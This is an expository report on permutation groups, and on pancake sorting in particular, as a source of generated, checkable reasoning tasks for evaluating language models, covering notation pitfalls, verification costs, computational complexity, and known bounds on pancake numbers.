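# Permutation groups as a source of verifiable reasoning tasks with tunable difficulty

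## What are permutation groups, and what tasks can be made from them?

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, such as a shuffle of a deck of cards. A permutation group is a set of permutations of the same objects with two properties: doing any two members one after the other gives another member, and the set contains the permutation that undoes each member. The largest such group on n objects is the symmetric group, S_n, which contains all n! (1 × 2 × … × n) permutations. That is 6 for three objects and 120 for five. By Cayley's theorem, every finite group has the same structure as some permutation group.

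Researchers who train and test language models use permutation groups because a short program can generate many puzzles from them, and a program can check many of the answers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of reshuffles. They chose this problem partly because many others, such as evaluating a logical expression, reduce to it when there are at least five objects.

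### Three pancakes and two flips

A stack of three pancakes of different sizes can be written as a list of numbers from top to bottom, where 1 is the smallest pancake and 3 is the largest. The sorted stack, with the largest pancake at the bottom, is 1 2 3. A cook can turn over the top two pancakes together, a move called r2, or all three, a move called r3.

The product of two permutations is the permutation that results from doing one and then the other. Starting from the sorted stack 1 2 3, the flip r2 gives 2 1 3 and r3 then gives 3 1 2, so the product r2 r3 takes 1 2 3 to 3 1 2. Doing r3 first and then r2 gives 2 3 1. The product therefore depends on the order, unlike the sum of two numbers.

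The identity is the permutation that leaves everything where it is, and the inverse of a permutation is the one that undoes it. Each flip is its own inverse, since flipping the same pancakes twice changes nothing. The inverse of r2 r3 is r3 r2, because the cook has to undo the last move first.

Generators are basic moves from which every element of a group can be built. The flips r2 and r3 generate all six arrangements of three pancakes, and *Generating the symmetric group by three prefix reversals* (2025) notes that the corresponding flips generate every arrangement of a stack of any height. Other choices of moves can generate fewer arrangements. With only r2, a cook can reach two stacks. A cook who must always do r2 and r3 as a pair can reach only 1 2 3, 3 1 2 and 2 3 1, which form a smaller permutation group inside S_3.

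A word is a finite sequence of generators, such as r2 r3 r2, and its length is the number of moves in it. In this report, moves apply from left to right.

### The ring of six stacks

The Cayley graph of a group is a map of it: one point for each element, and an edge wherever a single generator leads from one element to another. For three pancakes the map has six points, and two edges meet at each of them because there are two flips. Following the edges from the sorted stack gives a closed ring:

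1 2 3 —r2— 2 1 3 —r3— 3 1 2 —r2— 1 3 2 —r3— 2 3 1 —r2— 3 2 1 —r3— 1 2 3

A word is a walk on this graph. The distance of a stack is the length of the shortest word that joins it to the identity, here the sorted stack. The stacks 2 1 3 and 3 2 1 are at distance 1, 3 1 2 and 2 3 1 are at distance 2, and 1 3 2, on the opposite side of the ring, is at distance 3. The diameter is the largest distance between any two stacks. A Cayley graph looks the same from every vertex, so measuring from the sorted stack is enough to show that the diameter is 3. *On The Diameter of Pancake Graphs* (Harigovind and Nair, 2022) lists the same value for three pancakes.

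Blanco, Buehrle and Patidar (2019), in *On the number of pancake stacks requiring four flips to be sorted*, give formulas for the number of stacks at each distance. For three pancakes, the counts are 1, 2, 2 and 1 at distances 0 to 3. Repeating a flip immediately undoes it, so a word with no wasted moves must alternate between the two available flips, r2 and r3. This leaves exactly two such words of each positive length, one starting with r2 and one with r3. At length 3 these are r2 r3 r2 and r3 r2 r3, which both end at 1 3 2, so only one stack lies at distance 3.

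That coincidence is a relation in disguise. A relation is a word that equals the identity, or in terms of the map a walk that ends where it began. The word r2 r2 is a relation, but a trivial one: it steps along an edge and straight back. The shortest nontrivial relation goes once round the ring:

r2 r3 r2 r3 r2 r3 = 1

Here 1 is the identity. The word has length 6 and can be shortened to (r2 r3)³. Konstantinova and Son (2022), in *The girths of the cubic Pancake graphs*, report that the shortest cycle still has six edges for taller stacks.

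A presentation describes a group by generators and a list of relations from which all its other relations follow. For three pancakes, the relations r2 r2 = 1, r3 r3 = 1 and (r2 r3)³ = 1 are enough. The first two let us delete any immediate repeat, so every word reduces to one in which r2 and r3 alternate. The third lets us replace r2 r3 r2 r3 with r3 r2, and r3 r2 r3 r2 with r2 r3, so any alternating word of four or more flips can also be shortened. This leaves the empty word, r2, r3, r2 r3, r3 r2 and r2 r3 r2, since r3 r2 r3 equals r2 r3 r2. These six words match the six possible stacks, so no other relations are needed.

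### Four kinds of task

The table uses the same six stacks to give an example of each kind of task that evaluators make from permutation groups. Every prompt assumes, as above, that stacks read from top to bottom, moves apply from left to right, and 1 2 3 is sorted.

| Task | Sample prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Product task | Start from 1 2 3 and apply r2 r3 r2 r3. What is the stack now? | 2 3 1 |
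| Solving task | Find a sequence of flips that sorts 3 1 2. | r3 r2, or r2 r3 r2 r3, or any other that works |
| Shortest-solution task | Sort 1 3 2 in as few flips as possible. | r2 r3 r2, or r3 r2 r3 |
| Deriving an identity | Given r2 r2 = 1, r3 r3 = 1 and (r2 r3)³ = 1, derive r2 r3 r2 = r3 r2 r3. | Multiply both sides of the long relation on the right by r3, then r2, then r3, deleting doubled flips each time. |

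In the product task, the prompt gives the full sequence of moves, called a word, and the solver must keep track of the current arrangement after each move, which researchers call state tracking. Mathematicians call the task the word problem and often pose it as a yes-or-no question of whether the word equals the identity. A single mistake anywhere in a long word usually makes the answer wrong.

The solving task gives an arrangement and accepts any sequence of flips that sorts it. From 3 1 2, the cook can sort the stack by going back round the ring in two flips or forward in four. There are infinitely many other solutions, since inserting r2 r2 anywhere in a solution doesn't change the final arrangement.

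Asking for the shortest solution adds the claim that no other route is shorter. This is easy to see on a ring of six, but much harder to be sure of on the map of a tall stack or a Rubik's Cube.

Deriving an identity is different because the solver works on words and doesn't need to look at a stack. Anyone with three pancakes can confirm that r2 r3 r2 and r3 r2 r3 have the same effect by trying both, but in the derivation task the solver must give a chain of steps from the given relations to the new one, as in a proof.

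### Why a prompt must state its convention

The word r2 r3 can correctly be read from either end. If the pancakes start in the order 1 2 3, reading from the left means flipping two and then three, which gives 3 1 2, while reading from the right means flipping three and then two, which gives 2 3 1.

Right-to-left order comes from function notation, where g(f(x)) means applying f first and then g. Li and colleagues point out that the standard form a₁ ∘ a₀ therefore puts the later move on the left. They write a₀a₁ instead, to match the order in which a model receives its input. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) keeps the standard form for the same task. So does Kvinge's *PermuFormer* (2026), a study of a small model trained only on permutation problems. When Kvinge gave some of these problems to general-purpose language models, the prompt included a document explaining the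 notation.

Algebra software tends to multiply permutations from left to right instead. Given a, b and c, Wolfram's *PermutationProduct* function applies a, then b, then c. GAP, a system for computing with groups, multiplies (1,2,3) by (2,3,4) and returns (1,3)(2,4). In this notation (1,2,3) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1. Applying the left factor first gives GAP's result, while the opposite order gives (1,2)(3,4). The Python library SymPy also works from left to right, although its documentation page, *Permutations*, describes right-to-left order as the conventional one. Ness (2021), in *Permutation documentation question*, a post to the library's mailing list, asked why the documentation of the time described right-to-left order when the code seemed to do the reverse.

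A wrong reading can easily go unnoticed. Reversing a word of flips gives its inverse, so the two readings agree whenever the result is its own inverse. With three pancakes, four of the six stacks are their own inverses, and the error shows only in 3 1 2 and 2 3 1. With five pancakes, 26 of the 120 stacks are their own inverses.

A solver can also misread the lists themselves. A list of numbers can record either where each object goes or which object sits in each place, a distinction Hankin draws in *The permutation group*, a guide to a package for the programming language R. If the list 3 1 2 shows which pancake sits in each place, pancake 3 is on top. If it shows where each pancake goes, pancake 1 moves to the third place, pancake 2 to the first and pancake 3 to the second, which makes the stack 2 3 1. The two lists are always inverses of each other. As a result, when the task is a word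 of flips, a solver who mistakes both the order of the moves and the meaning of the list still gets the expected answer.

*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a set of sixteen small tasks for comparing the layers used to build language models, mixes the two meanings. One task is to find products of permutations from a numbered set of 60 of the 120 permutations of five objects. Number 1 is (0,1,3,4,2) and number 13 is (1,0,3,2,4). In the answer key, applying 1 and then 13 gives number 12, and the opposite order gives number 14. These answers treat each list as destinations. But the paper describes another permutation, number 15, as swapping the contents of positions, which treats the list as places. A reader who applies that description here, starting from the arrangement (0,1,3,4,2) and swapping the contents of positions as number 13 directs, gets number 14 instead of 12. This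 does no harm in *Tasklets*, because the small models learn the rule from 100,000 solved examples. A language model that had only the prompt and followed that description would be marked wrong.

Two sentences can fix this, one giving the order of the moves and the other explaining how to read the list. A single worked example can also settle both points, but it should use a permutation that is not its own inverse, since otherwise it would leave both unclear.

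### Why evaluators want generated, checkable, graded items

Language models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers. Their weakness is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test items in training, or material similar enough to raise its score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) includes paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items in its definition. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark validity, says contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and mentions generated tasks as one way to keep a benchmark up to date.

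Permutations suit that purpose because their number grows quickly with the number of objects. Three pancakes can be stacked in six ways, few enough to memorize, but twenty can be stacked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. There are about 6 × 10²⁰ ways to write a product of ten permutations of five objects. A tester can draw new items on the day of the test and be nearly certain that they have never been published, though that may not be enough to keep scores free of contamination.

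Generated tasks need automatic marking, since nobody can write answers by hand for an unlimited supply. *ReSyn* (2026), a method for producing such tasks in bulk, pairs each question with a checking program instead of a reference answer because many problems have several valid solutions. For example, the stack 1 3 2 can be sorted by either r2 r3 r2 or r3 r2 r3. A marker with only the first stored as the answer would reject the second, while a program that performs the flips and checks the result would accept both.

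Adjustable difficulty lets a test stay useful as models improve. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a library of task generators, gives each task difficulty settings to avoid the problems of benchmarks that are fixed in size or "quickly memorized". *RLVE* (2025) describes a task as a template, a program that fills it with random problems, and a program that grades the replies. A whole number d sets the difficulty. In its example of sorting a list of numbers, a larger d means a longer list. The designers expect longer lists to be harder, but only the scores can confirm this.

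For permutation puzzles the choice of d is less obvious. It could be the number of objects, the length of the word in a product task, the arrangement's distance from solved in a solving task, or the length of the relation behind an identity. These measures can differ even with three pancakes. The word r2 r3 r2 r3 has four flips, but the stack it produces is two flips from sorted.

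## Which answers can a program check cheaply, and which not?

A program can confirm that r2 r3 r2 r3 turns 1 2 3 into 2 3 1 just by doing the four flips. To confirm that 2 3 1 is two flips from sorted, it has to check a two-flip route and rule out every shorter one. So the amount of computation needed to check an answer depends on the question as well as the puzzle.

### Running the moves

In a product task, the checker repeats the solver's work. Each move rearranges at most n objects, so a word of L moves takes about L × n steps. Running a proposed solution of L moves in the solving task also takes about L × n steps. For a thousand moves on a hundred objects, that is 100,000 steps, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

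Checking takes more computation when even the shortest solution is very long. Suppose 100 objects lie in nine rings of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, and the only move turns every ring forward by one place. The sizes share no factors, so the rings first return to the start together after 2 × 3 × … × 23 = 223,092,870 turns. If the puzzle is one turn past solved, the player needs 223,092,869 more.

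Furst, Hopcroft and Luks (1980), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Permutation Groups*, avoid this problem with straight-line programs, in which each line is either a generator or a product of earlier lines. In the ring puzzle, line 2 can stand for two turns, line 3 for four and line 4 for eight, so fewer than sixty lines describe the whole solution. The paper proves that every element of a permutation group has a short program of this kind, even if its shortest word is very long, so a tester who accepts answers in this form can still check them quickly.

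### Can these moves solve it at all?

Suppose a cook with four pancakes may use only the flips r2 and r4. The cook can sort the stack 1 3 2 4 exactly when that arrangement belongs to the group generated by the two flips, so this is a membership question. For four pancakes, the cook could answer it by listing every reachable stack, but for n pancakes the list can contain as many as n! stacks.

Charles Sims developed the standard method in the late 1960s. It is called Schreier-Sims because it builds on earlier work by Otto Schreier. The method returns the objects to their original positions one at a time, using only words that leave the earlier ones in place.

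The program builds a table with one row per pancake. Row 1 holds one word for each place that pancake 1 can reach from the sorted stack, and that word takes it there. Row 2 does the same for pancake 2, but only with words that leave pancake 1 in its original place. Row 3 allows only words that leave pancakes 1 and 2 in their original places, and so on. The permutations allowed at each row form a subgroup of those allowed at the row before, and mathematicians call this sequence of groups a chain of stabilisers.

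To fill the table, the program sifts permutations through it, starting with where each one sends pancake 1. If row 1 already has a word for that place, the program applies the inverse of that word, which returns pancake 1 to its original place, and passes the resulting permutation to row 2. If the row has no such word, the program stores the permutation there and stops. A permutation that gets through every row has been reduced to the identity, so the table already covers it.

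For the cook's two flips, this goes as follows:

1. The flip r2 sends pancake 1 to the second place and r4 sends it to the fourth, so both go into row 1.
2. The program now sifts products of pairs of entries. The product r2 r4 sends pancake 1 to the third place, which is new, so it goes into row 1 too.
3. The product r4 r2 sends pancake 1 to the fourth place, where the table already has r4. Adding the inverse of r4, which is r4 itself, gives r4 r2 r4. This word turns 1 2 3 4 into 1 2 4 3, so it goes into row 3.
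4. All other products sift down to the identity, and the table is complete.

| Pancake | Places it can reach while the smaller ones stay home | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no move, r2, r2 r4, r4 |
| 2 | 2 | no move |
| 3 | 3, 4 | no move, r4 r2 r4 |
| 4 | 4 | no move |

Multiplying the numbers of places gives 4 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 8, so the cook can reach 8 of the 24 stacks. Pancakes 1 and 3 form a base, meaning their places determine the whole stack.

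To test 3 4 2 1, the program finds pancake 1 in fourth place and applies r4, which gives 1 2 4 3. Pancake 3 is now in fourth place, and r4 r2 r4 moves it to third place, which sorts the stack. Together, these steps give the solution r4 r4 r2 r4, although r2 r4 would have been enough. In 1 3 2 4, pancake 1 is already in first place, but pancake 2 is in third place, and row 2 has no word for that. No sequence of r2 and r4 can sort this stack, so a tester could include it as an item whose correct answer is "impossible".

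People used Sims's method for years before anyone worked out how its running time grows. Furst and colleagues proved that a version of it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the input size. Seress (2009) explains in *Permutation Groups* that the input size is the number of generators times n. The table has at most n² entries, so there are at most n⁴ pairs to sift. Each sift takes about n² steps, so the total is at most about n⁶ steps.

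Writing out the solution is harder, because table entries are words built from other words. Chervov, Obozov and colleagues (2026) note in *CayleyPy RL* that the resulting words are usually exponentially long. They tried GAP on a puzzle whose moves shift a row of objects one place left or right, or swap the first two, and it could find solutions only up to about 20 objects.

### Is there a shorter word?

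Even and Goldreich proved in 1981 that finding a shortest word is NP-hard in general (*The Minimum Length Generator Sequence is NP-Hard*). Lohrey and Rosowski state the result precisely in *On the complexity of diameter and related problems in permutation groups* (2023). The input is a list of permutations of n objects (the moves), a target that they can produce, and a number k in unary, written as k strokes. The question is whether some word of at most k moves produces the target.

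This problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, in this case the word itself. It is complete because a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

Lohrey and Rosowski give their own proof, using a puzzle that amounts to a row of light switches. Each switch is a pair of objects, and a move flips some of the switches by swapping the two objects in each of those pairs. They start from a logical formula, a list of clauses such as "x or not y" that must all hold, and give every variable and every clause a switch. Each variable has some moves that stand for "true" and others that stand for "false". Such a move flips the variable's switch, along with the switches of any selection of the clauses that this value satisfies.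 Other moves flip a single clause's switch. All switches start off, and the goal is to turn them all on.

Every variable's switch needs its own move, so a solution with only as many moves as variables uses one move for each, which sets that variable to true or false. The clause switches can all come on only if those values satisfy the formula, so deciding whether such a solution exists means solving the formula. Lohrey and Rosowski also arrange the formula so that one extra move is always enough. Deciding whether the shortest solution has k moves or k + 1, where k is the number of variables, is therefore already as hard as the whole problem. Finding a solution of any length is easy, because flipping the switches one at a time always works.

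Jerrum (1985), in *The complexity of finding minimum-length generator sequences*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when k is written in binary. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much more. Binary matters because a short number can stand for a word too long to serve as evidence, such as the word of length 223,092,869 in the ring puzzle. *Cyclic Shift Problems on Graphs* (2020) notes that Jerrum's result holds even with two generators.

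A word of k moves shows that k moves are enough, but to confirm that it is the shortest solution, a marker also needs evidence that k − 1 moves are not enough. No short evidence of this is known in general. Lohrey and Rosowski show that deciding whether the distance is exactly k, again with k in unary, is complete for DP, a class of problems that combine a question like "are k moves enough?" with one like "are k − 1 moves too few?"

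For some sets of moves, a program can find the shortest solution in polynomial time. Vergara (1997), in *Sorting by Bounded Permutations*, reports that Jerrum also found polynomial-time methods for several such sets, including swaps of neighbours, for which bubble sort is optimal, and swaps of any two objects. A small change in the rules can make a hard problem tractable. If a move can reverse any stretch of a list, finding the shortest solution is NP-hard. *Polynomial-time sortable stacks of burnt pancakes* (2010) reports that it takes polynomial time if each item also has a front and a back, and each reversal turns over the items in the stretch.

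### Pancakes and large cubes

Even and Goldreich's result allows any set of moves, so it leaves open whether a particular puzzle is hard. *Pancake Flipping Is Hard* (Bulteau, Fertin and Rusu, 2011) proves that finding the smallest number of flips to sort a stack of pancakes is NP-hard.

Their proof concerns breakpoints, the places where two neighbouring pancakes are not consecutive in size. The bottom also counts as a breakpoint if the largest pancake is not there. A flip removes at most one breakpoint, so a stack needs at least as many flips as it has breakpoints. The stack 5 2 3 1 4 has four breakpoints and can be sorted in four flips. Some stacks need more flips than they have breakpoints, such as 5 2 3 4 1, which has three breakpoints but needs four flips. Bulteau and colleagues show that even deciding whether a stack can be sorted in as many flips as it has breakpoints is NP-hard.

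Markers can sometimes confirm that a solution is as short as possible by counting breakpoints. If the solution has exactly as many flips as the stack has breakpoints, no shorter one exists.

Demaine, Eisenstat and Rudoy (2017) proved in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Optimally is NP-complete* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given position of an n × n × n cube can be solved in k moves, where a move turns any one layer. This holds whether a half turn counts as one move or two, and whether the goal is plain-coloured faces or every sticker in its original place. The proof converts a hard problem about routes that visit every point of a grid exactly once into cube positions. The problem is in NP even when k is written in binary, because every position has a solution of roughly n²/log n moves or fewer, so there is always a short solution to check when the answer is yes.

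### Why a small puzzle can still be easy

These theorems describe how the computation needed grows in the worst case as puzzles get larger without limit. Bulteau and colleagues turn a formula with l variables and k clauses into a stack of 31l + 98k pancakes. A formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses becomes a stack of 8,460 pancakes, yet a computer can solve the formula quickly by trying all 1,048,576 combinations of values. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a stack of ten or twenty pancakes is hard.

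The worst cases can also look unlike an ordinary puzzle. According to *Word Length and Diameter in Permutation Groups* (2026), the moves in Jerrum's proof imitate the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, together with a counter.

The hardness class doesn't matter for a fixed puzzle such as the 3 × 3 × 3 cube, because n never grows. Chervov and colleagues recount that the first practical optimal solver, from 1997, took 12 to 24 hours per cube, and that later programs solve several per second. For small enough puzzles, a program can compute every distance. Chervov and colleagues did this for their row of shifts and swaps with up to 15 objects, which have about 1.3 × 10¹² arrangements. The resulting list of distances is enough to answer any question about shortest solutions at that size.

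A tester therefore can't cite NP-hardness as evidence that the items in a benchmark are difficult.

### Groups without objects to move

A program can easily check a product of pancake flips by applying them to a stack, but a group presentation doesn't supply anything to apply the generators to. In the 1950s Pyotr Novikov and William Boone independently proved that, for some finite presentations, no program can decide for every word whether it equals the identity.

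A program can still find every "yes" by applying the relations in all possible ways, because it will eventually find a derivation if the word equals the identity. If it doesn't, the search may run forever, and no general method can compute how long to wait before giving up.

A tester can avoid this by starting from a permutation group and using a complete presentation of it. For example, if the three-pancake presentation leaves out (r2 r3)³ = 1, a solver can only insert or delete doubled flips, which can't reduce r2 r3 r2 r3 r2 r3 to the empty word, even though that word returns every pancake to its place. A checker that only tracked the pancakes' positions would wrongly accept the word as an identity that follows from the relations. To check a derivation, a program has to compare each step with the relations, which is quick.

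### What the costs mean for scoring

In this table, n is the number of objects and L is the number of moves in a word.

| Task | Generating an item | Solving it | Checking an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product task | Draw L random moves | About L × n steps | About L × n steps |
| Solving task | Scramble a solved puzzle | Polynomial time for a straight-line program, but the word can be exponentially long | About L × n steps |
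| Deciding whether any solution exists | Choose an arrangement | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Solution of at most k moves | Scramble with k moves | NP-complete in general if k is in unary | About L × n steps |
| Shortest-solution task | Scramble, then find the minimum | NP-hard in general, fast for some moves | Quick for the word, hard in general for the claim that it is shortest |
| Deriving an identity | Choose a word and relations | No method works for every presentation | Compare each step with the relations |

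Pass-or-fail grading suits the product and solving tasks because the check is exact and fast. A length limit makes sense for solving tasks because the checker has to multiply out whatever word the solver submits. Yes-or-no versions of the product task, such as asking whether a word equals the identity, are easier to guess. Every permutation is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes to make, and the identity is even. If half the words equal the identity and the rest give random permutations, a solver that works out only whether each word is even or odd can score about 75 percent by answering yes to the even ones.

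In shortest-solution tasks, counting the moves beyond the minimum distinguishes a solver that was one move over from one that was fifty over. The tester can get the minimum from a complete list of distances or an optimal solver. Without it, the tester has to compare with the best solution so far, which a solver may beat. Chervov and colleagues ran a public contest to find short sequences of moves for one particular arrangement of each size from 2 to 200 objects. No entrant found a sequence shorter than n(n − 1)/2 moves for n objects, which supports their conjecture that this is the minimum but doesn't prove it. Polynomial-time methods can sort any stack of pancakes in at most twice the minimum number of flips, so a tester who accepts that much excess rewards solvers that do no search.

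Partial credit is riskier. An obvious scheme counts how many objects end up in the right place, but Chervov and colleagues note that this count tracks distance from the solved state well only if each move affects few objects. A pancake flip can move the whole stack. The stack 6 5 4 3 2 1 has no pancake in its place but is one flip from sorted, while 1 3 2 4 5 6 has four of six in place but is three flips away. A solver given the second stack would earn two thirds of the marks for an empty answer, and its score would drop to zero after a first flip of r6.

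## How many flips can a stack of pancakes need?

The pancake problem first appeared in print in December 1975, according to *Some relations on prefix reversal generators of the symmetric and hyperoctahedral group* (2018). The mathematician Jacob E. Goodman posed it in the *American Mathematical Monthly* under the name Harry Dweighter, a pun on "harried waiter". In the problem, a waiter sorts a stack of pancakes, all of different sizes, by repeatedly grabbing some from the top and flipping them over. Goodman asked for the largest number of flips that a stack of n pancakes can require.

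The most flips a stack of n pancakes can need, written f(n), is the diameter of the Cayley graph whose generators are the flips r2 to rn. Nobody has found a formula for it.

Cohen and Blum (1995) point out in *On the problem of sorting burnt pancakes* that the question also matters for parallel computers. If each stack stands for a processor and each flip for a cable, the diameter is the longest route a message has to take. With nine pancakes, 362,880 processors need eight cables each, and no message takes more than ten steps. A hypercube, a standard network design, needs 18 cables per processor and up to 18 steps to connect 262,144 processors.

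### At most two flips per pancake

A simple method gives an upper bound. The cook flips the largest pancake to the top, then flips the whole stack to move it to the bottom. The cook then does the same with the second-largest pancake, leaving the bottom one in place, and so on up the stack. Each pancake needs at most two flips, so 2n flips are always enough. The last two pancakes need at most one flip between them, which lowers the bound to 2(n − 2) + 1, or 2n − 3.

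The method often wastes flips. For the stack 2 4 3 1 it uses five:

2 4 3 1 —r2— 4 2 3 1 —r4— 1 3 2 4 —r2— 3 1 2 4 —r3— 2 1 3 4 —r2— 1 2 3 4

Three flips, r3 r2 r4, would have done the job.

### At least one flip per breakpoint

The number of breakpoints, which some researchers call gaps, is a lower bound on the number of flips needed, because a flip removes at most one breakpoint. Flipping the top three pancakes, for example, reverses their order, but each still touches the same pancakes within the group. The only new contact is between the fourth pancake and the one now resting on it.

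The stack 2 4 1 3 has four breakpoints, one at each of its three contacts and one at the bottom. MathWorld's *Pancake Sorting* gives the flips 2, 4, 3, 2 for it, and each of them removes one breakpoint:

| Stack | Breakpoints | Next flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 4 | r2 |
| 4 2 1 3 | 3 | r4 |
| 3 1 2 4 | 2 | r3 |
| 2 1 3 4 | 1 | r2 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | none |

The solution has as many flips as the stack has breakpoints, so it is as short as possible.

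The stack 1 3 2 needs three flips, though it has only two breakpoints, one between 1 and 3 and one at the bottom. The flip r2 gives 3 1 2 and the flip r3 gives 2 3 1, both of which still have two breakpoints. The first flip is therefore always a waste, the usual term for a flip that doesn't reduce the number of breakpoints. At least two more flips must follow, so the minimum is three.

For 18 of the 24 stacks of four pancakes, the number of breakpoints equals the minimum number of flips, and for the other six it is one too low. If a task asks only for the minimum number of flips, a solver can score 75 percent on these stacks by counting breakpoints, without finding any way to sort them. Asking for the flips themselves prevents this shortcut.

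For every n ≥ 4, some stack has a breakpoint at every position. For even n, one such stack has all the even sizes above all the odd ones, each group in increasing order, as in 2 4 6 1 3 5. So f(n) is at least n, and it is less than 2n by the largest-first method. Researchers have worked since 1975 to narrow that range.

### Raising the lower bound

To prove that f(n) is larger than n, it is enough to find a stack with n breakpoints that nobody can sort without wastes. Michael Garey, David Johnson and Shen Lin of Bell Labs showed that at least n + 1 flips are necessary once there are six or more pancakes. Gates and Papadimitriou (1979), in *Bounds for Sorting by Prefix Reversal*, found stacks in which the number of wastes grows with n. (Gates is the William Gates who co-founded Microsoft.)

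Their stack consists of blocks of eight pancakes in the order 1 7 5 3 6 4 2 8. The next block has the same pattern with the sizes 9 to 16, but upside down so that 8 and 9 don't touch, and the blocks continue to alternate. The proof tracks each block's frame, which consists of the outer pancakes 1 7 at one end and 2 8 at the other. In any solution, each frame is eventually broken permanently, and a single flip can't do this to two frames. If the flip that breaks one frame is not a waste, every flip that can then remove a breakpoint only rearranges pancakes of the same block, and such flips run out before the next frame breaks. A waste must therefore occur at one of the two breaks or between them. A waste that coincides with a break can count for the stretches before and after it, so there is at least one waste for every two blocks. The n/8 blocks therefore require at least n/16 wastes, for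 a total of at least 17n/16 flips.

Gates and Papadimitriou suggested that blocks of seven might give a slightly higher lower bound. Mohammad Heydari and Hal Sudborough proved in 1997 that they do, using the block 1 7 5 3 6 4 2. When n is a multiple of 14, sorting a stack built from these blocks takes at least one waste for every two blocks, or n/14 wastes, and so at least 15n/14 flips.

Heydari and Sudborough conjectured that their stack needs 8n/7 − 1 flips, or about one waste per block. Amano (2024), in *(15/14)n Flips are (almost) Sufficient to Sort Heydari and Sudborough's Pancake Stack*, disproved this by giving a sequence that sorts the stack in 15n/14 + 2 flips, so a better lower bound will need a different stack.

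### Lowering the upper bound

The largest-first method builds a single sorted run from the bottom up, while Gates and Papadimitriou's method lets runs of consecutive pancakes form anywhere in the stack and joins them later. The goal is to put the top pancake next to the one a size larger or smaller, which usually takes one flip. It takes four when both of those pancakes sit at the lower ends of runs, because flipping the top pancake down onto either of them would split a run. The four flips join both runs and the top pancake into one run, creating two new contacts between consecutive sizes.

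In the worst case, about n/3 single flips create one such contact each and about n/3 four-flip sequences create two each, for a total of about 5n/3 flips. The method treats the largest and smallest pancakes as consecutive, so it can end with a stack like 3 4 5 1 2, which takes up to four more flips to sort. The exact bound is (5n + 5)/3. Ervin Györi and György Turán found the same bound independently.

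This bound stood for thirty years, until Bhadrachalam Chitturi, Sudborough and five colleagues lowered it to 18n/11 plus a constant in 2009. Their proof also grows runs, but it scores the state of the stack with a potential function and shows that some short series of flips always raises the score fast enough. Hunter (2022), in *A new upper bound to (a variant of) the pancake problem*, reports that this took a computer-assisted check of 2,220 cases. The multiple of n fell only from 1.667 to 1.636. Hunter studied the version in which the cook may also flip pancakes at the bottom of the stack, and argues that any bound below 3n/2 will require new techniques for both versions.

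The bounds have barely changed since. Jäger and Oijid (2026), in *Exact Number of Flips Required to Sort a Burnt Stack of Pancakes*, list 15n/14 as the current lower bound and 18n/11 as the current upper bound. The only change they report is that Marcin Peczarski added the constant 9/14 to the lower bound in 2025, which raises it by less than one flip for a stack of any height. No AI system appears to have improved either bound so far.

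Some stacks of 100 pancakes need at least 105 flips, and Gates and Papadimitriou's method sorts any stack of that size in at most 168. The 18n/11 upper bound is about 164 flips plus a constant.

### Exact values up to 19 pancakes

For small stacks, computers have settled the question. Cibulka (2009), in *Average number of flips in pancake sorting*, lists the diameters for 2 to 19 pancakes, which follow a simple pattern:

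| Number of pancakes, n | Diameter, f(n) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | n |
| 6 to 10 | n + 1 |
| 11 to 18 | n + 2 |
| 19 | 22, which is n + 3 |

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists these numbers as A058986. Garey, Johnson and Lin knew the first seven. According to Harigovind and Nair, Heydari and Sudborough extended the list to 13 pancakes, and Japanese groups extended it to 15 in 2005 and 17 in 2006.

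Trying every stack soon becomes impossible, since 19 pancakes have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ arrangements. The programs avoid most of them using the largest-first argument. Two flips are enough to put the largest pancake at the bottom, and moving it after that never helps. So if a stack of 18 needs 21 flips, the 17 pancakes left above the largest one must need at least 19. The programs therefore only need to take the hardest stacks of 17, add an 18th pancake in every way that could produce a harder stack, and solve each result.

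Cibulka's program found 65,758,725 stacks of 17 that need 19 flips, about one in 5.4 million. The computation was spread over many machines and took the equivalent of 5,133 days, or about 14 years, on a single processor core, according to *Pancake sorting*, the Charles University page with Cibulka's data and programs. Checking the candidates with 18 pancakes took only about a week. None needed 21 flips, and Heydari and Sudborough already had a stack of 18 that needed 20, so f(18) is 20. An extra pancake adds at most two flips, so f(19) is at most 22. Heydari and Sudborough also had a stack of 19 that needed 22, so f(19) is 22.

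### How far away most stacks are

The diameter describes only the hardest stacks. MathWorld also gives the number of stacks at every distance:

| Pancakes | 0 flips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | | | | |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | | | |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | | | | |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 3 | | | |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 35 | 48 | 20 | | |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 79 | 199 | 281 | 133 | 2 |

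Of the 720 stacks of six pancakes, 613 need four, five or six flips. Shuffling six pancakes at random will rarely produce an easy item and almost never one of the hardest, so a tester who wants an even spread of difficulty has to choose stacks by how many flips they need.

The number of hardest stacks doesn't always increase with the number of pancakes. It is 20 for five pancakes, 2 for six, 35 for seven and 455 for eight. The two for six are 4 6 2 5 1 3 and its inverse, 5 3 6 1 4 2. Cohen and Blum prove that the inverse of a hardest stack is also a hardest stack, since reversing a sequence of flips inverts the permutation without changing the number of flips. Both six-pancake stacks have six breakpoints, one fewer than the seven flips they need.

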